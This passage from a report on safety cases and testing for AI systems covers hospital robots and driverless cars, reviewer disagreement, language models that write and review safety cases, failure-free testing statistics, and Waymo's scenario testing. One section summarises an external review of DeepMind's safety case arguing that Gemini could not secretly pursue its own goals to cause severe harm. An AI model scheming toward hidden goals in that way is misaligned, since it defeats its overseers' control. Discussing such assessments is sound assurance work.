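### Guards or direct evidence

These methods leave open how much of the argument should depend on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to depend on that component as little as possible. They argue that nobody understands the inner workings of such components well enough to show how they will behave in every circumstance, and that testing cannot make up for this when failures must be extremely rare. They prefer to rely on "guards", simpler parts that check the system while it runs and step in when necessary.

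Their clearest example is an AI-controlled aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can take over. The safety argument then doesn't depend on how well the AI flies. The magnetic strip at the emergency department and the switch in the robot's bumper serve a similar purpose. Adelard's advice to Britain's nuclear regulator takes the same approach, but it is hardly independent support, since Bloomfield co-founded the consultancy.

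AMLAS takes the alternative approach of collecting direct evidence about the component from its data, training and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both have merit and treat them as two ends of a spectrum. The practical disagreement is over what to do when no simple guard can recognise the danger.

The oxygen tube is such a case. It gives way when the robot pushes it, so the bumper switch doesn't react, and a laser scanner that sweeps at shin height passes over it. The robot has to recognise the tube in a camera image, which requires a learned component. A guard against missed tubes would therefore also need a learned component, with much the same weaknesses.

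Driverless cars constantly face this problem. Ordinary software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs the positions of surrounding objects, which the car's AI supplies. A separate emergency brake helps with obstacles straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that one US study needed 37 categories to classify crashes by human drivers, and that in tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A more sensitive brake would catch more dangers but also stop the car unnecessarily more often.

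Supporters of guards can respond to this problem in two ways. They can simplify the job, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track or keeping robots in service corridors that patients never enter. This is convincing, but it gives up part of the service. They can also add a second perception system of a different design. If each system misses one danger in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss only one in 100 million. But some scenes, probably including a transparent tube on a shiny floor, are hard for any system, so Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can feasibly demonstrate the independence.

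In the hospital, at least, direct evidence works better than its critics might expect. Suppose a tube lies across a robot's path once in 500 hours, the robot misses 1% of tubes, and one snagged tube in five injures the patient. The rate is 1/500 × 1/100 × 1/5, or one injury per 250,000 hours. That is 40% of the hospital's target rate, a lot for one hazard but not obviously unacceptable. A developer could plausibly show a 99% detection rate with a few thousand images, if they resemble the hospital's own floors, lighting and tubes.

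The same approach falls far short for fatal crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that driverless cars should cause at most about one per ten million hours, and suspect that the public will demand far better. No collection of images comes close to demonstrating such a low rate. Mathematical methods can guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter a model's output, but so far they work only for relatively simple systems, and an output that stays the same can still be wrong. It therefore seems reasonable to rest part of the safety argument on direct evidence where occasional minor injuries are tolerable, but where missing an object could kill someone, the developer needs to add a guard or give the machine a more limited task.

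### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson warns that arguing that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. Waymo tries to counter this bias with extra columns, but Leveson objects to the whole exercise and would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. In the robot example, a team that had to support the injury claim would measure the force on a dummy, get a good figure and move on. If the team instead had to find ways for the robot to injure a patient, it would probably soon think of the walking frame.

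Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for faults into the case or leave it to someone else. Assurance 2.0 requires defeaters, Waymo has its case written by people other than the owners of its methods, and outside reviewers can adopt the attitude that Leveson recommends. This is a good reply, but it implies that the format alone gives no protection. Authors who choose their own defeaters can pick ones that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that authors record the rationale, assumptions and possible impact of each doubt. It says this is especially important for doubts the authors dismissed, since a reviewer may want to reopen them.

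The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the consultancy QinetiQ had produced a safety case for the fleet. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and QinetiQ had not checked the work properly. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

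Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and the work of the organisation that runs the system. In effect, he replies to the sceptics that the method had produced a visible list of unresolved hazards, and that people who trusted the aircraft didn't act on it. That is fair, but the same could happen in a hospital, where staff may come to trust a robot after a year without incidents. Before signing, a manager can at least take a few minutes to count the open entries in the hazard log.

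### What reviewers find and whether they agree

The GSN standard sets out a review in four stages. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form for faults such as unsupported claims or circular reasoning. They next ask whether it is complete and unambiguous, and finally whether it is convincing. The stages become harder, and Yu and colleagues report that reviewers of large cases sometimes check only the presentation. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), existing software tools also mostly check structure and give little help with the content or the evidence.

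The worst mistakes in a safety argument tend to be in its content, and a tidy diagram can reproduce them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) states that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. Instead, the requirements themselves were inadequate. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

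*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is a rare detailed account of a review, though it doesn't concern a physical system. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. They found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm", that it left defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) unresolved, and that the tests only weakly supported the claim about real use.

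The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Checking the form of the diagram would not reveal a false premise like this one.

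The review is weaker evidence for any particular method. Bloomfield, a co-author, helped to invent the method the team used, and the reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which introduces another bias. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and listed doubts, and those lists already contained many of the later findings. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. The reviewers had all studied the method the week before, so it may have helped even then, but experience and separate reading seem to explain much of the result. The two people who tried formally weighing the evidence found the exercise useful, though they had no direct use for its outputs.

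A review by six people working one day a week for three months takes about 78 person-days, far more than an NHS clinical safety officer could spend on one technology. A hospital could do such a review only by sharing the work with other hospitals that buy the same robot.

Agreement between reviewers is low even on small tasks. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed ratings from an earlier experiment by Viger and colleagues. In that experiment, two safety experts rated about 170 defeaters that a language model wrote for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. They scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, the place in the argument and the reason.

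Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the reasons given for the cruise-control defeaters, the experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Both gave the top score so often that 57% agreement would be expected by chance, which made kappa −0.024. The highest kappa in the six comparisons was 0.442, for the place in the argument.

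Kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same, and two experts are a tiny sample, but 56% agreement on a three-point scale is still poor. If a hospital sends its safety case to one expert, the verdict may depend a good deal on which expert it chose.

None of these studies planted known errors in a safety case and counted how many the reviewers found, so they don't show what share of errors reviewers catch. They also didn't compare reviewers given a diagram with reviewers given the same argument in prose. Yu and colleagues repeat the usual case for diagrams, that prose is ambiguous and full of cross-references, but offer no measurements to support it.

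### Language models as authors and reviewers

Because reviewers are scarce and disagree, researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. Yu and colleagues had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four existing cases, including one for a drug-infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's driverless-car software. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four review criteria and three styles of instruction, producing 960 reviews in total.

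The models rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their averages all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, so they agreed that the cases were mediocre overall, but they disagreed about which ones were mediocre and why. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was negative in nine of 12 comparisons and never higher than 0.15.

Some of the reviews were good. For example, DeepSeek-R1's review identified that the case for the infusion pump contained no evidence for its claim about preventing overdoses, and included suggestions for suitable tests. Reviews were much more informative when the researchers set out the steps of a review. On a scale where 1 is most informative, the models averaged between 1.1 and 2.05 with those steps, compared with between 2.65 and 3.65 with a simple request. But every model's reviews sometimes included false details, such as parts of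 the argument that did not exist, and some models failed to list all the duplicate labels when told to. One researcher scored all the reviews, so the informativeness figures depend on a single person's judgement.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably invent less. But better models may not remove the disagreement, because human experts also disagree and there is no agreed correct review to train a model on.

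Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the rating of defeaters instead. They trained a classifier on examples where the two experts agreed, and it reached a respectable average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. However, the training examples leave out the cases that divided the experts, where a hospital would most want help. The classifier also learned to imitate judgements about whether a defeater is specific and reasonable, so its ratings don't show whether the danger is real.

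Language models can also write safety cases. Odu, Belle and Wang tried this for Baidu's driving software in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*. Rohlinger and colleagues, in their survey of related work, report that Odu and others found model-written cases "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify critical systems without human intervention.

The most sceptical assessment is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers (Graydon and Lehman, 2025). They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested whether the idea worked. Some of these only asked a model questions about notation that can be answered from online manuals. Others compared a model's output with human work. In one experiment, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But the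 examples came from papers older than the model's training data, so the model may have been reproducing text from that data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated the benefit of using LLMs for this work.

Graydon and Lehman's concern about cost may also apply to later models than the ones they reviewed. Writing a safety case is expensive because people have to think about how a system could fail, and they might skip some of that thinking if a model writes the text. Supervising a model's output is also a different job from looking for faults directly, and researchers know little about how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with a cheaper aid, a checklist of common defeaters. A hospital could try both on its own robot. Two people would write down their doubts separately, then one would use the checklist and the other a model, and the hospital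 would count how many real problems each aid added.

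## Statistical theory: what failure-free testing can prove

The hospital's safety case relies on 12,000 robot-hours of supervised trials, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether that is enough. They can use statistics to settle part of the disagreement, by calculating how long a system must run without a failure to support a stated failure rate.

### Why it takes three times the interval

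Suppose the robots injure people at a constant rate of r per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. Divide a trial of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of an injury in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance of no injuries in the whole trial is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt).

That chance falls to 5% when rt equals ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 3/r hours. If the robots run for 3/r hours and injure nobody, either their true rate is below r or the hospital has seen something that had at most a one-in-20 chance. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below r.

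The hospital's target is one injuring contact per 100,000 robot-hours, so to show they meet it, the robots have to run for about 300,000 hours without one. The fleet of 20 would take 936 days, or more than two and a half years. Robots that only just met the target would injure three people, on average, in that time. This would hardly be a test before deployment, since the hospital would already be running the full service among patients.

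Allowing for one injury makes the trial much longer. The chance of at most one injury is exp(−rt) × (1 + rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 4.74. The hospital then needs about 474,000 hours, or just over four years. It also has to choose between the two trials in advance. If it plans for 300,000 hours and extends the trial only after an injury, a robot exactly at the limit has a second way to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

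A robot that is safer than the target can still fail this test. A robot with half the target rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without injuring anyone, and even one with a tenth of the target rate has only a 74% chance. If an injury occurred in the second year, the trial would not yet have proved that the robot meets its target, but the robot might still meet it.

### Matching human drivers on deaths

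*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

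The latest full-year rate hardly changes the result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate than the whole year, so the full-year figure is safer to use.

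Fleet size matters more. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's driverless fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars. A hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 272 million miles in under two years. Most of those miles would come after release, though, so the report's main conclusion that a company cannot demonstrate such a low death rate by test-driving beforehand still holds.

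Kalra and Paddock's larger figures are for tests in which some deaths can occur. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models of this kind use a bell-shaped distribution that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

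The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from a different formula. It also makes little difference to the 11 billion, because about 99 people would die over that distance, enough for the approximation to work. But it does matter for much safer cars. If cars have a tenth of the death rate of human-driven cars, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that such cars would have about a 92% chance of passing a trial of 435 million miles that allows one death. Proving that cars are safer than human drivers therefore takes hundreds of millions of miles if they are far safer, and billions if they are only slightly safer.

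### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers had met this problem in aircraft software decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

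Such requirements are more reasonable than they look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement may save little testing time, because the gains shrink as testing continues. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command-and-control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them achieves less.

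Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can catch another's mistakes. This helps, but it is hard to show how much. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate about one joint failure in 33 million hours, which is over 300 times too optimistic. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

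Butler and Finelli's argument applies to rates below one failure per ten million hours. The hospital's target is 100 times less demanding, so testing against it is slow and expensive but possible. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

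Systems that make few decisions are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test would take about 16 months if a program receives one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Such a test might suit a program that advises a plant operator, but the testers would need about 400 million realistic inputs and a quick way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

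### What has to stay the same

The robots' injury rate will vary, because corridors are busier at noon than at six in the morning. The formula still limits the average rate over the trial, but that limit may not apply afterwards if the mix of conditions changes. For example, a trial that runs from April to September does not test the robots in low winter sun on polished floors.

In the earlier example, robots cause an average of one injury per million hours in ordinary corridors. If they stayed out of the emergency department, they would have a 74% chance of completing 300,000 hours without an injury. That record would give the hospital no information about the risk of then letting them into the department, where the injury rate is ten times the target.

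A comparison with human drivers also depends on where they drive. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 the traffic death rate per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A driverless fleet in Rhode Island could match the national average and still have more than twice the state's overall death rate.

Supervision can also distort a trial, because people may give a robot more room when a member of staff walks beside it. Simulated hours count towards the total only if the simulator reproduces the real mix of conditions, including the ones its designers did not think of.

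Injuries are unlikely to be independent because all the robots run the same software. If a new floor polish confuses their cameras, several people could be hurt in one morning. If injuries come in clusters of three on average, a trial without injuries bounds the rate of clusters, not of individual injuries, and the hospital needs 900,000 hours to support its injury target. The blog Driverless Future makes a similar criticism of the RAND report, which counts deaths although one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, deaths outnumber fatal crashes by about 9%, so counting crashes would lengthen the test only modestly.

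A large fleet can complete the hours the formula requires while operating in only a narrow range of conditions. If 10,000 robots each ran 16 hours a day, they would complete 300,000 hours in less than two days, during which they might encounter one kind of weather and no fire drill. The formula is no use for deliberate attacks, because someone who finds a weakness can exploit it in every robot on the same day.

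### What an update does to the old record

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same for all 936 days. If the maker updates it every month, each version runs for only about 9,600 hours. A month without injuries then shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one per 3,200 hours, a limit 31 times the target. The hospital could add the months together, but only by assuming that each new version is as safe as the old ones, which is what it wants to find out.

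Kalra and Paddock note in the journal version of *Driving to safety* that developers will change their cars during years of testing, so they may have to drive even further. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. The concern is greater for a retrained model than for a small repair to conventional code.

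The maker may argue that the change is too small to matter much. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for simple machines, where engineers can replace the weakest part with a better one and keep most of their confidence in the rest. Even in simple machines, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

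A history of successful updates helps only a little. If all ten previous updates went well and the hospital knows nothing else, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of going wrong.

The reply is stronger if an unchanged safeguard limits the harm. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a conventional safety subsystem might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while its learned components change. The robot's bumper switch and speed limit could do this for collisions with people. Zhao and colleagues call the assumption of a constant rate a first approximation, because a new model can fail in ways the subsystem does not handle. For example, the bumper switch would not help if the updated robot no longer recognised oxygen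 tubes.

Small doubts also add up. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the current version meets the target, and 90% sure each time that an update doesn't make the robot less safe. After one update, it can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target. After five updates without fresh evidence, that minimum falls to 45%.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The maker can also reply that there is already evidence about every new version before it enters the corridors, because engineers have reviewed its design, measured the force of its collisions and tested its software. Bayesian statistics combines the belief justified by this work, called the prior, with the results of the trial.

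A clean record on its own supports only weak conclusions about reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and sees a system run for t hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will survive another t hours. After 12,000 clean hours, the hospital could give even odds of another 12,000, far short of 100,000. Anyone who wants to draw a strong conclusion from a short trial must therefore start with a strong belief about the failure rate and be able to justify it.

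An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. Analysts often use a mathematically convenient curve to supply these probabilities, which can make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with it.

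For example, suppose that the robot's engineers aim for one injury per million hours, ten times better than the target, and that the earlier evidence makes the hospital 90% confident that they have succeeded. In the least favourable case, a successful design only just achieves one injury per million hours. An unsuccessful one is only just worse than the target, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. The chance of running 83,000 hours without an injury is then about 92% for the successful design and 44% for the unsuccessful one. The hospital's confidence that the robot meets the target becomes

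(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95.

The fleet would complete those hours in about 260 days instead of 936. However, if the hospital were only 50% confident at the start, it would need 327,000 hours, slightly more than under the simple formula. The 95% here is the probability that the robot meets the target, given what the hospital believed beforehand, whereas in the simple formula it means that a robot that misses the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

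The saving therefore depends on the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound, with some caution about data quality. For robots with learned components, that history is short, and a maker who wants to finish in 260 days has an incentive to settle on 90%. One researcher who reworked the RAND problem in this way accepts, in a message to a safety engineers' mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. The hospital would do well to have someone other than the maker set the figure, and to record the reasons before the trial begins.

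Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to systems that have been updated. The assessor states a belief about how the failure rates before and after the update are related, and that belief determines how much the old record counts as evidence about the updated system.

### Counting contacts instead of injuries

Minor events happen more often, so testing can show sooner whether they are rare enough. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company needs 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars match human drivers, but only 1.6 million without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that crashes might be the more important measure, because seat belts and air bags will still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), replying in the same online discussion, added that the comparison works only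 if the driverless cars face the same conditions as human drivers, and as often.

It also works only if the same share of minor events turns into severe ones. In the RAND figures, human drivers have about one death per 174 reported crashes. Driverless cars with a quarter as many crashes but one death per 40 crashes would have 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the 1.09 for human drivers. This could happen if the cars avoided nearly all minor collisions in car parks but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed.

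People must also count minor events the same way for human drivers and automated vehicles. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated 382 with unreported crashes included. A company that records every scrape would look worse than it is if compared with the lower figure.

Some substitutes depend on human behaviour as much as on the machine's. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on the trend in how often test drivers take over from the car. A driver who has come to trust the car may take over less often even if the car has not improved.

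The hospital's safety case already uses contacts as a substitute for injuries, limiting them to one per 2,000 hours. The three contacts in its 12,000 hours of trials give only about 85% confidence in that limit. At 95% confidence, they support a limit of one contact per 1,550 hours. If one contact in 50 injures someone, the corresponding limit is one injury per 77,000 hours, which misses the target. Three contacts in 15,500 hours would have supported the original limit at 95% confidence.

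The figure of one in 50 is harder to establish. The hospital would have to see about 150 contacts without an injury to show it with 95% confidence by observation alone. At one contact per 2,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours, which is the same trial the hospital was trying to avoid. Counting contacts saves time only because the force measurements provide that figure, but the dummy used in them stood more firmly than a patient with a walking frame.

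## Controlled tests: simulation, closed courses and laboratory trials

Engineers can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. If an oxygen tube lies across a robot's path once every 500 hours, the hospital's robots would have encountered only about 24 tubes in their 12,000 hours of supervised trials. A test team could lay 24 tubes on the floor in a morning. The team would learn how often the robot fails to detect a tube, but it would still need hospital records to find out how often tubes lie on the floor and how often a snagged tube injures someone.

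### From a blind corner to a list of tests

Suppose the hospital wants to test the blind corner by the lifts. Engineers first describe in words a situation in which a person leaves the lift and crosses the robot's path. They then set ranges for the factors that could matter, such as the person's walking speed and the lighting. Finally, they choose exact values for each run, such as a patient with a walking frame who moves at 0.5 metres per second and appears 1.5 metres ahead in dim light. Engineers call these three levels of detail functional, logical and concrete scenarios.

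The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. Four walking speeds, five distances, four kinds of lighting, four walking aids and three robot loads make 960 combinations. Running each combination ten times, at two minutes a run, would take 320 hours for this one corner. Test teams therefore choose a few values to represent each range and run most of the tests in simulation.

The team also has to define a pass. A fixed rule, such as "no contact", is simple, but it fails the robot even when a child runs out half a metre ahead and nobody could have stopped in time. The team could instead compare the robot with a careful porter pushing a trolley. That excuses unavoidable collisions, but the result depends on how good the team assumes the porter is.

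The team can estimate how much its scenario list covers by checking it against events the team did not choose, such as those in the hospital's log of surprises. If 30 out of 40 events resemble a scenario on the list, the list covers about 75% of events of that kind. The estimate leaves out anything that has not happened yet.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a computer model of a driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written by six Waymo employees, describes the tests the company ran before it offered driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The method is still one of Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria.

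Every test begins with another road user doing something unexpected, such as running a red light. The reference driver, which Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is sober and looking at the danger when it begins. No human drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something.

One part of the model sets the reaction time. Researchers fitted it to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and found that reaction time rises in a straight line with the time that the surprise takes to unfold:

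reaction time = a + b × unfolding time.

If a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.7 (both invented values), the reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds to a cyclist who swerves within half a second, and after 1.8 seconds to a car that drifts across over two seconds. Waymo uses a lower value of a for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, so its cars have to match a quicker reference driver around these less protected road users.

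The other part of the model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome. This makes the reference harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose before knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A car that only equalled this demanding standard would still leave 16% of the risk.

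Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and road user. In each group, its software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The software has to pass every group of scenarios, but good results can offset bad ones within a group. If the software collides in 20 scenarios and the reference driver in 22, the software passes, even if the reference driver would have avoided 15 of those 20 collisions. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical for the software to beat the reference driver in every variation. Favarò and colleagues report that by 2025 the minimum passing score varied between groups, so an outsider cannot tell whether the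 software still has to match the reference driver in every group.

The collision total excludes collisions in which the Waymo car is stationary or is hit only on its rear two-thirds. The tests also do not estimate whether an emergency stop would cause another car to run into the Waymo. Because someone else starts every conflict in these tests, a perfect score would be no evidence that the car stays out of a closed construction zone.

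### How Waymo built 13,000 scenarios

Waymo's engineers began with combinations of road users, manoeuvres, road layouts and traffic signals. They removed those that could not lead to a conflict or were outside the operational design domain, then checked the rest against national crash databases to make sure no known type of crash was missing. Police reports contain little about the seconds before an impact, so the engineers also used video from studies of ordinary driving and recordings from Waymo's own cars.

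Waymo first wrote the list for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and had to extend it for San Francisco. Its cars were 50 times as likely to come across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco as in Chandler. In San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, they met fast scooter and skateboard riders at close range 17 times as often as in Chandler. The engineers added pedestrians who break out of a crowd, scooter riders who suddenly leave a crossing, and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

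Staff acted out many of these scenes on a closed track, with mannequins where a person would have been in danger, and recorded the car's sensor data. They could then use software to move another vehicle closer or make it faster. The track had no trams, so the engineers generated sensor data for tram scenes artificially.

A scenario in which every driver would crash, or none would, does not help to compare drivers. The engineers checked whether a group contained enough informative scenarios by running the reference driver with several reaction times. If the slower versions did not crash significantly more often than the quicker ones, they added scenarios to the group.

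The final set had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Pedestrians or cyclists featured in 48% of them and vehicles in the other 52%. The software met the standard for both collisions and serious-injury events. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell by how much it passed. Readers also cannot convert the result into a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The result applies to the 2022 software, on streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph.

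Waymo then checked the list's coverage against events from the road. Staff reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and, according to simulation, the car would otherwise have collided after another road user did something surprising. The list had no equivalent scenario for 106 of these cases (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill these gaps, but measuring the improvement in coverage would require a new set of events.

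Even a clear change in a score can be hard to interpret. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's system had more simulated collisions than the old one, though it still met the standard. The new version braked early and hard, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo's staff judged the new behaviour more cautious and changed nothing. They were probably right, but they reached this explanation only after seeing the worse score.

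### Does the simulator behave like the road?

Waymo scores all these tests in simulation, including the ones it first staged on a track, so an error in the simulator could affect every group of tests. The simulator runs the car's own software on recorded or artificial sensor data. It also adds processing delays, which the engineers set near the slow end of the range they measure in cars on the road.

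Before each launch of driverless service, staff repeat about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. They use soft mannequins and let the car continue even if it hits one. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as occur on the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at every moment, so that the simulation does not show the car slowing down sooner than it really does.

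Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator's results are conservative in this comparison, but not by how much. When they ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, a group's collision score almost always changed by 1.5% or less. This rules out large random variation, but not errors that recur in every run.

Comparing totals can also hide errors. Suppose the maker of the hospital's robots runs 200 scenarios both in simulation and in a real corridor. Eight scenarios end in a collision in both settings, nine only in simulation, and three only in the corridor. The simulator missed three of the 11 real collisions, but its higher total of 17 makes it appear to overstate the risk. The maker should study the three missed collisions first, because they show where the simulator understates the risk.

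Waymo's track check works only with soft targets, so it does not cover the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles. These scenarios tend to have the highest closing speeds, and testers are reluctant to stage them with real cars.

Roboticists made a larger comparison, with more than 1,600 real runs of a two-armed robot under eight versions of a learned controller. Their simulator accurately predicted how the versions would perform relative to one another, which is enough to choose a version. But the hospital also needs to know how often the chosen version fails, and a simulator can rank every version correctly while getting all their failure rates wrong.

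### Rare cases written by AI agents

People mostly stage the accidents they can imagine, so researchers have tried using language models to write test scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a University of York system that runs on a single laptop. One model writes layouts of obstacles and a second model criticises them. A simulator then runs a robot through each layout 50 times. If the robot fails often enough, for example by completing the task in 45 runs or fewer, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise it must write different ones.

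The simulated robot had no rear-facing sensor. It had learned to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The researchers tested it on 512 layouts from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators.

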